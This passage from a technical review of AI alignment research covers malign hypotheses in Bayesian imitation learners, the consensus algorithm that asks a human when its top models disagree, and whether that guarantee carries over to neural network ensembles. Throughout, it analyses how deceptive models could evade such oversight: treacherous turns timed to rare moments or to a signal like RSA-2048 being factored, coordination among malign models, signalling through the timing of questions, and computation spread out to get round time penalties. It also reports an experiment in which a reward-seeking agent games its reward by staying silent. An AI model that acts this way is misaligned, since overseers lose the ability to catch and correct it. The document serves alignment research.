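Cohen and Hutter address this problem in their reply to Christiano's argument about agents in simple universes. They repeat Cohen's argument that a shorter program could select important decisions directly, without any agents. They add that intelligence alone would not lead the agents to carry out their plan, since they would also have to disregard the resources it would take, that it would probably fail, and that they could never check whether it had worked. As in the earlier exchange, nobody has written out the programs to compare their lengths.

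Cohen and Hutter discuss another rival to the human model, raised by the researcher David Krueger, that doesn't involve beings in other universes. Krueger argues that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would". An imitator might use the simpler rule to explain some of its data, then achieve X by seizing resources that no human would seize.

Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to explain all its data together. A model in which the demonstrator acts like a human in most contexts but optimally in a few special ones is more cumbersome than one in which the demonstrator always acts like a human. The data would also quickly rule out optimal planning in any context they cover, because no human has ever planned optimally in this sense.

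### Situations that have never come up

Data can't rule out the optimal planner in contexts they don't cover. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and his co-authors show how much this matters when a Bayesian imitator is the base policy for a system that seeks reward.

Any model of the help desk worker can be given an exception so that, once a message in Finnish arrives, it does whatever brings nearly the highest possible reward. Until the first such message, the altered model makes the same predictions as the original, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. The exception lengthens the program, which must now describe the reward, the event and a target for the reward, and include code to search for a suitable plan. If this adds 100 bits, the altered model has at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original's weight.

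That is far too little for the imitator to follow the exception on its own, so Cohen and Hutter's objection to cumbersome models holds when the system only imitates. But a system that maximizes reward looks for such possibilities. According to the first theorem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, once the event occurs, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward with a total KL penalty of at most about 100 bits. This is about 69 in natural logarithms, which the earlier examples use, or 0.00007 per step over a million steps.

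The penalty doesn't keep growing, because the base policy treats the system's actions as further evidence about the demonstrator. After the system has behaved in the new way for a while, the base policy assigns high probability to it continuing. The bound holds even if the real demonstrator would never behave that way.

More demonstrations barely help. As they make some events familiar, the simplest event that has not yet occurred takes longer to describe, but Cohen and his co-authors prove that its description length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

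The theorem concerns ideal predictors with the universal prior, so Cohen and his co-authors also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model close to the state of the art at the time. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral playing the student. The agent received a higher reward when a separate model rated the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral also served as the agent's base policy, and they capped the agent's total KL divergence from it at 10 or 20 per conversation, depending on the run.

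With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and gave the agent half the maximum reward each time. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to further silence. With a budget of 10, the agent did this less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the untrained base model's to the agent's 89% of the time when the agent had the larger budget and 85% when it had the smaller one.

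A budget of 10 lets the agent switch completely to a behavior that the base model would show in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and his co-authors doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly doesn't respond to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". The agent therefore probably stayed closer to the base model than to the people that model was trained to imitate.

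The experiment shows that a system can exploit simple, inhuman behavior that an imitator hasn't ruled out. It does not test the claim that high reward itself makes a behavior simple to describe, because silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian learner, and Cohen and his co-authors say that both the model and the training process were too weak to test the full theory.

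The proposed fix is a base policy that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any model in the top set. If the true model is in that set, the policy blocks anything the demonstrator would never do. A benign approximation could take the true model's place, but only if it also predicts correctly what the demonstrator would never do in a new situation. Demonstrations from before that situation arises can't test whether it does.

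## How much more weight malign hypotheses may have, and what that costs in questions to the human

Demonstrations can't rule out malign models that copy the human perfectly until their treacherous turn. The number of questions needed to guard against such models depends on p(malign)/p(true), the ratio of their total prior weight to that of the true model. If this ratio is high, the imitator can still be safe with a low enough alpha, but it may have to ask the human many more questions.

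Estimates of the ratio differ enormously. Cohen's best guess is that it is below 1. Christiano assigns "significant probability" to 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which is about 10³⁰.

### Which program is shorter

Cohen argued in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that the true model should have a shorter program than a malign one. A malign model has to work out what the human would do and also decide when and how to deceive. The first part, run alone, would be an honest model, and Cohen expected it to be simpler than the whole.

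Christiano replied that a program can compute a component longer than itself and then use it. For example, a table of the best moves in all chess endgames with few pieces is very large, but a short program can generate it from the rules of chess and then look up moves in it. Similarly, if the true model is a detailed simulation of a human, a shorter program might first compute the simulation's code and then run it. The part that computes the code could be a reasoner with its own goals, and it could change the code before running it.

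An honest program might compress the human using the same reasoning as a malign one, without the malign program's goals. Christiano considered this the most important step. If it always worked, designers would need no further protection, because they could use the simplest model that fits the data. Cohen answered that this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case he was wrong. He later told Demski that a problem can be worth taking seriously even if it has only a 10% chance of existing.

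Christiano thought Cohen's view was clearly wrong for very large searches, where agents in simple universes would appear, and probably wrong for smaller models too. He wanted someone to study smaller models more seriously.

Cohen also argued that Christiano's position leads to an endless regress. Suppose that whatever process generates the data, some malign model will outrank it. If the data came from that malign model, a second one should outrank the first, a third should outrank the second, and so on. Christiano answered that the advantage arises only once. The first malign model replaces a poor simplicity prior with a better one and so finds the truth faster, but there is no reason to expect a second model to gain in the same way. This answer avoids the regress, and it also implies that designers could reduce the advantage by starting with a better prior.

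Demski makes a weaker claim than Christiano. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, he argues that nobody knows how to prove that malign programs must be longer than benign ones. A program that predicts people already needs a description of goals and planning, which a malign program can reuse. If the task is as broad as predicting text, the program may also need to describe how people train AI systems, and a malign program could use that description to time a treacherous turn. Demski adds that inserting a short piece of code might turn any hypothesis into a treacherous one.

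These points suggest that malign programs need not be much longer than honest ones, but they don't explain how malign programs could have far more weight. In the standard version of the universal prior, each piece of code marks its own end, and the weights of all possible pieces add up to at most 1. If every malign program consisted of the true program plus inserted code, the ratio of their total weight to the true program's weight would therefore be at most 1. A large ratio requires malign programs that produce the same predictions with less code, as Christiano describes.

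### A hundred bits in a trillion

If the models are a trillion bits long, Christiano would not be surprised if the true model needed 100 bits more than a malign one, which is a tiny difference relative to their length. The table compares only the shortest program of each kind and shows how the ratio of their weights depends on the difference in length.

| Extra length of the true program | Share of a trillion bits | Ratio |
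|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 in 100 billion | About 1,000 |
| 100 bits | 1 in 10 billion | About 10³⁰ |
| 10,000 bits | 1 in 100 million | About 10³⁰¹⁰ |
| 100 million bits | 1 in 10,000 | About 10 to the power of 30 million |

Cohen had hoped that even if the true model was not the shortest, it would not be much longer. Christiano asked whether "much" meant 0.01% or a tiny fraction of that. Cohen said he hadn't thought in percentages and had pictured random noise in the number of bits.

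Noise of that kind could favor either side. If the difference in length follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of a million bits, the chance that the two lengths are within 20 bits of each other is about 1 in 60,000. In nearly all other cases, the ratio is either so small that malign models hardly matter or so large that no practical alpha could compensate.

The comparison with a trillion bits may exaggerate the likely difference, though. Two programs that contain the same description of a human share most of their length, and only the rest affects the ratio. If the rest is a few hundred bits long, a difference of 100 bits is a sizable fraction of it. Nobody has shown how much the two programs would share, so we can't tell from the percentages whether a large ratio is likely.

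### Penalties for slow programs

If short programs can be malign, designers might penalize running time as well as length. One standard measure, Levin complexity, adds one bit each time the running time doubles. Suppose a malign program is 100 bits shorter than the true one but takes a billion times as long. Its extra running time would add about 30 bits, so it would still rank above the true program by about 70 bits. With a penalty of four bits per doubling, the extra time would add about 120 bits, and the malign program would rank below the true one.

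Demski doubts that a stronger penalty would solve the problem. A human brain can do only a roughly fixed amount of processing per output, so its total computation grows in proportion to the number of outputs. Every program's computation grows at least that fast, because it must spend some time on each output. A limit on how fast computation grows therefore can't exclude humanlike intelligence without excluding every other program too.

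A malign program could also spread its planning over many decisions. Suppose a treacherous turn requires breaking the encryption of an important password, which takes 10¹⁵ steps. In a traffic control system that makes a billion decisions, the program could do this with a million extra steps per decision, so the penalty would delay the turn but not prevent it.

Another approach ignores length and looks for the smallest logical circuit that does the task, in the hope that small circuits would contain simple tables of answers and no planning. But a table for 100-bit inputs needs 2¹⁰⁰ entries, so a clever algorithm usually needs a much smaller circuit. Demski notes that Hubinger and Kosoy have each proposed examples in which the smallest circuit is dangerous, though he doesn't regard either as conclusive.

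Some researchers argue that time penalties make the problem worse, because a program with little time benefits from having goals it can use to choose which calculations are worth doing, and a plain simulation of physics has none. Demski thinks there is too little information to judge. The penalty also applies to the true model, so if that model simulates a brain in detail while a malign one takes shortcuts, penalizing time would increase the malign model's weight relative to the true model's.

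Kosoy proposed a different change to the prior. In the argument about agents in simulated universes, much of the agents' advantage comes from the rule that turns a universe's history into data. Her prior first selects a program, favoring simpler ones, and then a random machine, usually a large one, to translate the program's output into predictions. Every hypothesis loses prior weight for a large translation machine whether or not it needs one, so agents gain little from living in a universe whose output is easy to locate.

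Christiano had considered something similar and found a loophole. A hypothesis might describe a giant universe that runs every possible computation, then use the translation machine to pick out the right one. Kosoy calculated that, under her prior, if the right program has 1,000 bits and the machine has a million internal states, the chance that a random machine contains the necessary rule is roughly 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰. Writing the program directly multiplies the prior probability by about 10⁻³⁰¹, a far smaller penalty.

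Christiano still feared that attackers would find some other gap unless designers got every detail right. Kosoy thought that most flaws in a prior would do little harm, because a flaw that favors some universes would also tend to shape the beliefs of agents who evolved there. Those agents would therefore mostly target universes of the same kind and gain little weight relative to the true hypothesis in ours.

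Christiano preferred a learner that could match an attacker's reasoning. If agents inside a hypothesis realized that some decisions mattered more, the learner should realize it too and adjust its beliefs. He considered this a first line of defense because a learner that reasons worse than its attackers would be in trouble anyway. He didn't provide an algorithm, and Kosoy only expected that her prior could be "some kind of theorem", so neither method yet gives designers a value for the ratio.

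### When every decision needs a question

Christiano began the discussion with an example of how many questions to the human a large number of malign hypotheses could require, even if she never acts at random. The imitator has N hypotheses about her, one of them true, and faces N decisions. On one decision, all the bad hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, all but one of the bad hypotheses predict the right action, and under the remaining one, that action would be catastrophic. The table shows a case with five hypotheses, where A to D are bad.

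| Decision | Majority | Dissenter | Correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True, B, C, D | A | Majority |
| 2 | True, A, C, D | B | Majority |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | True | Dissenter |
| 4 | True, A, B, D | C | Majority |
| 5 | True, A, B, C | D | Majority |

In each of the five decisions, four hypotheses disagree with one, and the imitator can't tell which hypothesis is true. If it followed the majority, it would be right four times and cause a catastrophe once. Christiano concluded that it must ask the human every time.

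Cohen agreed with the conclusion but noted that the decisions don't remain quite symmetrical, because each answer rules out some hypotheses. In the table, the first two answers rule out A and B. The third rules out both C and D, after which the imitator needs no more questions. But it has to ask at every decision until the dangerous one has passed. If the dangerous decision is equally likely to come at any point, the imitator asks about N/2 questions on average, or 500,000 for a million hypotheses.

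With equal prior weights, the true hypothesis has weight 1/N, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/p(true). Christiano wanted a better result that used the fact that such malign hypotheses are unusual. He also expected a stricter safety target to require more questions. He thought an imitator allowed to raise the probability of a catastrophe by at most 1% would need at least on the order of 100 questions, and a limit of one in a million would require on the order of a million. Cohen doubted that any method could do better, though he had not worked it out.

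Cohen considered the example with N decisions "pretty preposterous" as a picture of the real world. One question removes every model that errs at that moment, so a few questions may be enough if many models err together. The table below gives the number of questions needed before at most one malign model remains, assuming the same share of the remaining models errs each time.

| Share that errs together | About a million malign models (2²⁰) | 2¹⁰⁰ malign models |
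|---|---|---|
| Half | 20 | 100 |
| 10% | 132 | 658 |
| 1% | 1,380 | 6,897 |
| One model at a time | About 1 million | About 10³⁰ |

In the first three rows, the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of models. Cohen expected this to continue for some time even among malign models, because some moments are much better for a treacherous turn than others and many models would turn at the same moments. But as Christiano objected, a competent model errs very rarely, so it might be unrealistic to expect a fixed share of models to err at each question.

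Cohen also noted that a high ratio doesn't by itself require many questions. If a single malign model has 1,000 times the weight of the true one, one question is enough to expose its treacherous turn. Christiano answered that if a malign program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, adding bits to it produces about 2¹⁰⁰ malign programs that are still shorter than the true one. Cohen accepted this. If the added bits did nothing, all these programs would err at the same time and one question would remove them. But the bits could set the date of the treacherous turn, and 20 bits are enough to give each of a million programs a different date.

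### Kosoy's algorithm

Kosoy sketched an algorithm for which the number of questions to the human depends on the ratio instead of on p(true) alone. It covers a human who never acts at random and has two possible actions, 0 and 1. The designers have to know a lower bound δ on the prior weight of the true hypothesis and an upper bound ε on the combined prior weight of all malign hypotheses. The algorithm discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ.

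At each step, the algorithm separately adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict 0 and those that predict 1. It chooses the prediction with more weight if the difference is greater than ε or if no remaining hypothesis predicts the other value. Otherwise it asks the human and removes the hypotheses that were wrong. The table gives examples with ε = 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001.

| Weight predicting 0 | Weight predicting 1 | Response |
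|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | Choose 0 |
| 0.4502 | 0.4498 | Ask |
| 0.0006 | 0.0003 | Ask |
| 0.0006 | 0 | Choose 0 |

When the two sides differ in weight by more than ε, malign hypotheses can't have decided the result, because even if all of them were on the heavier side, the benign hypotheses there would still outweigh the other side. When all the remaining hypotheses agree, the true one agrees too, because no answer can rule it out.

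The number of questions has two parts. Early on, the algorithm asks only when the two sides are almost equal, so each answer removes about half of the remaining weight. After about log₂(1/ε) questions, the total is close to ε. From then on, malign hypotheses could make up most of what remains, and the algorithm asks whenever there is any disagreement. Each answer removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ, which allows roughly ε/δ more questions. The total is of the order of

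log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With ε = 2⁻¹⁰ and δ = 2⁻²⁰, the formula gives 10 + 1,024, or about 1,000 questions. If δ is 2⁻¹¹⁰ instead, the first term is still 10, but the second, ε/δ, is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Asking that many questions at one per second would take about 40 billion trillion years. In Christiano's example, malign hypotheses have nearly all the weight, so ε is close to 1. Since δ is 1/N, the formula again gives about N questions.

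Christiano agreed that this settles the number of questions when the learner is Bayesian and the human never acts at random. If she sometimes does, malign hypotheses can slightly change the predicted probabilities of her actions instead of making an obvious mistake. He expected the number of questions in that case to grow with the square of the ratio, to about a million for a ratio of 1,024 and about 10⁶⁰ for a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰. Kosoy thought extending the algorithm to random choices was mostly a technical matter. Cohen was less sure, because the probability of asking can shrink toward zero while the expected number of questions still grows without limit.

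The algorithm also relies on a strong assumption about benign hypotheses. In the first row of the table, it chooses 0 even though the true hypothesis may be among the 30% that predict 1. Kosoy assumes this is safe because a predictor without malign hypotheses would make the same choice. She wanted a formal justification for this, and had noted earlier that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a harmless hypothesis.

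Suppose one model of a cook turns on the gas and then lights it, while another opens a window and then leaves the kitchen. If a learner follows the first model for one step and the second model for the next, it turns on the gas and leaves. Kosoy suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy takes a long program to describe, even given a description of the demonstrator.

### Whether malign hypotheses would coordinate

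The number of questions also depends on whether malign models make their treacherous turns at different times. If they did, they could wear out the human's patience. Cohen argued that no model has a reason to contribute to this, because a model that errs while the true one is in the top set triggers a question and is then ruled out, so only the models that waited can benefit. Wearing out the human is therefore a public good among malign models, and each would prefer to leave it to the others.

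Christiano replied that models might spread their errors over different moments out of self-interest. If many others are likely to err at the best moment and trigger a question to the human, a model has a better chance of success at a less popular moment. Cohen compared this to competing firms that drive their profits to zero. Christiano answered that if firms had more countries to choose from than competitors, they would avoid the crowded markets. Cohen agreed that the risk of discovery matters, but said it has to be weighed against the greater effect of a false prediction at an important moment.

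Malign models can be spread across different moments even without such reasoning. If 1,000 models are each assigned at random to one of a million moments, almost all will land on different moments and force about 1,000 questions. If a million models are assigned among 10,000 moments, they will almost certainly cover every moment and force 10,000 questions. The number of questions cannot exceed the number of decisions, so with a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ the practical danger is an imitator that asks the human at every important step for as long as it runs.

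Hubinger asked why deceptive models shouldn't solve a coordination problem. Cohen answered that they have only one chance, don't interact and can't punish models that take advantage of them. He argued that some models will always exploit the cooperation of others, so a model that cooperates inevitably benefits the exploiters too. Hubinger replied that models that cooperate regardless also exist and should eventually do better. Cohen thought such models would need extra code to cooperate, which would reduce their weight. He compared the exploiters to people who eat the fruit on public trees before it is ripe and leave nothing for those who wait.

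The commenter Ofer suggested that models might cooperate because they partly share one another's goals. A model might prefer that another deceptive model seize control if its own attempt had a 0.1% chance of success and failure would end the experiment. Cohen accepted that some models might reason this way but expected them to have little weight, because most malign models would probably value a world run by another malign model about as little as one run by humans.

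Christiano then gave an argument that doesn't require the malign models to cooperate. Suppose there are a billion competent malign models and the designers will accept a billion questions from the imitator. If the imitator wouldn't ask a question at one of the billion best opportunities for treachery, a competent model would use that opportunity. The designers should therefore expect at least as much harm as treachery at the billionth-best opportunity would cause.

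Cohen objected that the imitator asks a question when a model in the top set makes a different prediction, so it doesn't have to decide in advance which moments to guard. If alpha is low enough, every attempt triggers a question, however many there have been. The remaining models can succeed only if the operators lose patience and quietly raise alpha. He measured the burden on the human by the long-run share of steps with a question, not by the total number of questions. His answer works if the designers keep accepting questions for as long as the attempts continue. If they allow only a fixed number and then raise alpha, Christiano's argument applies.

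Cohen conceded that a malign model with no chance of success could still influence events slightly. At the help desk, the demonstrator answers 80% of messages and escalates 20%. Suppose a malign model in the top set gives escalation a probability of zero. The imitator then answers 80% of messages itself and refers the other 20% to the demonstrator. She escalates 20% of those, so the overall escalation rate falls from 20% to 4%. This lasts until her first escalation, which rules the model out after 25 messages on average.

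### Control over when the imitator asks

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski raises an objection that holds even if the true hypothesis never leaves the top set. A malign hypothesis can trigger a question at any step by disagreeing. It could do so when the human is likely to answer poorly, or when asking would itself set off a disaster. Every question has some effect on the world, and one moment when that effect grows into a catastrophe is enough. Demski considers this the "deal-breaker" for the consensus algorithm. It also contradicts Kosoy's assumption that asking can't make safe behavior unsafe.

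Cohen replies in part, as he did about the self-driving car, that asking does no extra damage because the imitator would copy a poor answer even without asking.

Cohen also argued that a malign model can communicate very little through its questions. It can choose the timing of only one question before the human's answer rules it out, and choosing one step out of about a million conveys 20 bits. As an example, he wrote step 469,712 in binary as 01110010101011010000 and asked what anyone could do with it, even if they believed it came from a wise and friendly agent. He doubted that even a billion well-timed questions could lead to human extinction.

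If several models were to spell out a longer message, any other model in the top set could spoil it by triggering extra questions. Cohen also suggested adding a one-in-a-million chance of a question at every step. Over a million steps, this would produce about one random question, so nobody could be sure that a given question came from a malign model.

Demski assumed that a sufficiently intelligent attacker could exploit any channel to the outside world. Cohen agreed that this was a sensible assumption for choosing what to work on, but not that it was true. It implies that a 20-bit channel is as dangerous as an unlimited one, but he thought the 20-bit channel was probably safe and the unlimited one probably wasn't.

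Cohen's calculation answers the worry about hidden messages from a single model well. It is less reassuring if there are many models, because together they could determine a long sequence of steps with and without questions. A model that isn't cooperating with them can add a question but can't remove one, so it can garble the message but not block it entirely. The calculation also doesn't address the physical effects of asking. A phone call that distracts a surgeon does the same harm whether or not it carries information. The theorems about whole histories don't cover this case either, because it violates their fairness condition.

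Christiano raised a related concern about systems that wait for an answer. If many imitators have learned from similar data, a single unusual event could make all of them stop and ask at the same time. A team that can handle the average number of questions might then be unable to respond while much of the world's machinery stands still. In response, Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project to research how to organize the world, instead of putting trillions of robots under this kind of oversight.

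### No limit on how late a question may come

Demski's final objection is that if designers try to get through the dangerous questions in a safe training environment before they use the system, they can't know when to stop training. The questions become rarer, but no computer can calculate a date by which the last one will have come, even if the hypotheses include only programs below a certain length.

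A short malign program can copy the human for an extremely long time before it errs. For example, it can start with x = 2 and replace x with 2^x four times, which gives 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with 19,729 digits, and err only after that many steps. Slightly longer programs can specify much later times. A program can also copy the human until some other computation finishes, and no general method can determine whether a computation will ever finish.

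The latest possible date therefore grows with program length at least roughly as fast as the "busy beaver" function, which gives the longest time a program of a given length can run before it stops. This function eventually outgrows every function a computer can calculate.

The objection is compatible with the limits on the number of questions. In Kosoy's example with about 1,000 questions, nearly all might come in the first year and the last a million years later. Most programs that turn malign so late would never matter, because the system would be out of use long before then. But a program that turns malign after 50 years is also short, and no feasible training period would expose it.

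Demski concludes that the system might need human feedback at any point in the future. Cohen accepts this and considers it a small burden, since one person could answer questions from many systems. If 1,000 systems each asked one question a day and each answer took five minutes, about ten people working eight-hour shifts could answer them all, provided the questions didn't all arrive together.

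## Whether the guarantee can be carried over to neural networks

The consensus algorithm queries a human when the top hypotheses on a ranked list disagree. Training a neural network does not produce such a list. A network is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes them in many small steps that tend to reduce the error on the training data. SGD ends with one setting of the parameters, which amounts to one hypothesis, and does not record other settings that would have fit the data equally well.

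### Training as MAP selection

Hubinger first objected that *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* assumed the whole problem away by treating the trained imitator as a perfect Bayesian, when nobody can guarantee that a trained network is one. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the Bayesian part is the procedure that selects among models. The models can contain planners of their own, and the procedure could select a bad model, so an algorithm that makes this unlikely does address the problem. Hubinger agreed that he had misread the setup and withdrew the comment.

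He still believed most of the danger lies in the ways SGD differs from Bayesian updating. Shah also thought the result doesn't address most of the practical difficulty. Hubinger added that more computing power wouldn't change this, because developers would always prefer to use it for a more efficient method like SGD.

Kosoy replied that even a perfect Bayesian risks selecting a malign model, and that the lack of a good mathematical theory of deep learning is a separate and broader problem. She expected any effective learning method to be approximately Bayesian, meaning that the amount of data it needs has a good bound relative to some rich prior. Hubinger accepted that SGD must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but he thought it most resembled MAP prediction with some simplicity prior, and he didn't see how to get the top N hypotheses from a method that finds only the first.

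Hubinger illustrated the danger with two networks that contain the same planner. One has the goal its designers intended, while the other has an arbitrary goal and behaves well during training only so that it can pursue that goal later. The networks therefore differ in length by roughly as much as their goals do. He expected the intended goal to be much longer, because it has to encode everything the designers want. If the intended goal took 1,000 bits and the arbitrary one took 100, the deceptive network would have 2⁹⁰⁰ times as much prior weight, and no training data could change this ratio because both networks behave identically during training.

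A MAP learner would pick the deceptive network even if the ratio were only 1.01. For a consensus algorithm, a ratio that small is harmless at any reasonable alpha, so losing the ranked list matters a lot. But the example assumes that both networks are planners with a goal. A network that only predicts what a human would do may not need a goal, which is why Cohen expects the honest model to be shorter.

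### A network that learns to abstain

Kosoy suggested training a single network to detect when it should ask the user. Designers would generate a huge variety of artificial environments, for example with random programs or networks with random parameters. They would know the true probabilities in each environment, so they could score the network's predictions exactly. Asking the user would score zero. In one version, a prediction would score 1 minus 0.9 times the largest ratio between a predicted probability and the true one.

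At the help desk, where the demonstrator answers 80% of messages and escalates 20%, a perfect prediction would score 0.1. If the network gave escalation a probability of 30%, the largest ratio would be 1.5 and the score −0.35. The network therefore does best by predicting only when it is fairly sure that none of its probabilities is more than about 11% too high. Kosoy said this exact formula was probably not right, but something similar might work.

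Hubinger objected that a score doesn't determine what a network ends up pursuing. A deceptive network would score well during training and cause harm later. Kosoy answered that testing can make this unlikely. If the network runs without failure in n artificial environments, each for as long as its planned use, the chance of a failure in use falls to roughly 1/n. To reduce that chance to about one in 1,000 for a year of use, designers would need about 1,000 simulated years, a large but not impossible amount.

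Her calculation works for failures that occur at random, but Hubinger was worried about a network that waits for a signal. His example was RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. A network could behave well until it learned that someone had factored the number, and designers can't reproduce that signal in training because they don't know the factors.

Kosoy also argued that any training method powerful enough to be dangerous must be able to produce a network that can abstain. A malign network that makes a false prediction on purpose must contain the information that the prediction is false, so it already has the information it needs to abstain. Hubinger replied that this information may appear only while the network runs. Training might find a simple rule such as "work out how to achieve X, then do it" without finding the more complicated rule that uses the same information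 to abstain. Kosoy saw no reason for the abstaining rule to be much longer, since her scoring formula is short.

They didn't settle this, and the exchange came back to realizability. Kosoy's network can't distinguish training from deployment if the real world is a typical sample from the artificial environments, but Hubinger seriously doubted that it is. Kosoy's proposal doesn't use a ranked list of hypotheses, but it still needs a demanding form of the realizability assumption.

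### Many networks in place of the top set

The most direct substitute for a top set is to train many networks from different random starting points and act only when they agree. Kosoy thought that if SGD resembles MAP selection, repeating it with different starting points or added noise might produce something like the top N hypotheses.

In the discussion of *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski accepted that this was the best one could expect for deep learning. But it changes the guarantee, because nobody knows whether 100 trained networks are the 100 most probable ones. Designers have to assume that training produces a benign network often enough for one to turn up in 100 runs, rather than that the top 100 hypotheses include a benign one.

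Suppose each run has a 10% chance of producing a safe network. If the runs are independent, the chance that all N networks are unsafe is 0.9ᴺ. Getting this below 1% takes 44 runs, and getting it below one in a million takes 132. If the runs are fully correlated, the networks are either all safe or all unsafe, and the chance that all are unsafe stays at 90% regardless of N.

Real runs probably fall in between. The table includes two cases in which any two runs have a correlation of 0.1. In the "shared cause" case, one common factor has a 10% chance of deciding the outcome of every run, and otherwise the runs are independent. In the "varying odds" case, the chance of a safe run varies between training methods, following a beta distribution with a mean of 10%, and the designers don't know the chance for their own method.

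| Runs | Independent | Shared cause | Varying odds | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 40% | 48% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 9.0% | 9.7% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Below 10⁻⁴⁵ | 9.0% | 1.3% | 90% |

With a shared cause, the chance that every run is unsafe never falls below 9%, so a correlation that looks small can remove most of the benefit of a large ensemble. The two middle columns differ by a factor of seven at 1,000 runs, even though the correlation between any two runs is the same in both.

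Demski expected the runs to fail together. He cited research on "lottery tickets", small parts of a network that are present at its random starting point and that training strengthens. A large enough network probably starts with some malign tickets, and the same training method may strengthen them nearly every time. Hubinger likewise cited evidence that large networks trained the same way behave alike, and more so as they grow.

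Demski also objected to the computing power required, since an ensemble of N networks takes N times as much to train and run. He thought N would have to be very large, because at least one network must be benign and predict at least as well as the malign ones. A benign network that predicted less well would either trigger constant questions or be dropped from the ensemble. Christiano made a similar estimate of the computing power needed to run the system, and expected it to grow in proportion to the ratio of the malign hypotheses' weight to the true hypothesis's weight.

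Cohen argued that consensus is no slower than MAP, since a learner has to examine many hypotheses to find the best one and can keep the runners-up. Demski agreed that this holds for an idealized learner that ranks its hypotheses. But SGD's only alternatives to the final network are earlier versions of it. These are similar to the final version but worse, so they would raise many useless alarms. If the final network is malign, the earlier ones may also already contain the beginnings of the same problem.

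Cohen did not want to train enormous numbers of networks either. He thought that any method able to find a generally intelligent system must search a wide range of hypotheses, and that if SGD can do it, very different hypotheses must lie close together in the space it searches. The problem would then be to extract diverse models from a single network, perhaps with some changes to training. He did not claim that this would be easy, and he noted that the process that proposes the hypotheses might itself be open to attack.

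Demski asked how anyone would check for agreement among models inside one network, and Cohen had no method. Demski also reported that people he knew had thought hard about the consensus algorithm for well over ten hours and concluded that it was fruitless. Cohen's answer is sensible as a research plan, since a few days of failed attempts can't show that no method exists. But until somebody finds one, the guarantee doesn't apply to a trained network.

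### How often different networks make the same mistake

Since that discussion, researchers have compared the errors of many language models. Such a comparison is about calibration if it measures how often models are right when they agree. Strong realizability requires more, because the same true or benign model has to stay in the set at every step.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined three collections of 349, 71 and 20 models. In one collection, each question had three wrong options, so two models that both erred would choose the same option a third of the time by chance. The models agreed substantially more often than that. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or architecture, were similar in size, or were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) sorted 130 models into five performance bands and compared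 each model only with models from other developers in its band. It found that their mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased. Both results concern calibration and suggest that agreement between two models becomes weaker evidence as models improve.

Using models from different developers may help only a little. Among nine models in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), pairs with the same pre-training lineage gave the same wrong answer 42.0% of the time when both erred, and pairs with different lineages did so 43.9% of the time. Both figures are 10 to 12 percentage points above chance. The sample is small, but the result does not support the idea that different origins are enough to make errors independent.

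Some pairs of models are much more useful in an ensemble than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) had each model answer graduate-level science questions five times. Among the pairs of answers in which at least one was wrong, the share with the same wrong answer ranged from 46.5% for one pair of models to 2.1% for another. Designers could measure this and choose models that rarely give the same wrong answer. The measurement is again about calibration, because ordinary errors on science questions don't show whether two networks would make a treacherous turn together.

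A common measure of shared errors is the number of independent voters to which an ensemble is equivalent. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models from eight families on questions about images and found that the ensemble was equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters. *Odds Law* (2026) derives a general formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)γ), where n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

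These figures are for voting, so they understate the protection from a scheme that asks a question whenever even one run disagrees. In the table above, 1,000 runs with a correlation of 0.1 protect as well as 23 independent runs in the shared cause case and 41 in the varying odds case.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how differently majority-vote and consensus schemes can perform. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%, so a consensus scheme, which asks for help when the models disagree, would give a wrong answer without asking on at most 1.6%. It would have to ask on at least 14.1% of questions, because the models were all right on at most 84.3% and all wrong on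 1.6%.

These numbers have some bearing on strong realizability. At least one model almost always gave the correct answer, but even the best model was wrong on nearly one question in ten. A learner that lowered a model's posterior weight after each confident mistake would eventually give every model a low weight, which is Demski's point about hypotheses that are each right about different things.

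*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers to measure how often all of them fail at once. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Chen also proves that such correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails, which is why the two middle columns of the earlier table can differ. The 5.2% estimate rests on only 17 problems, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%, and comes from a single-author preprint.

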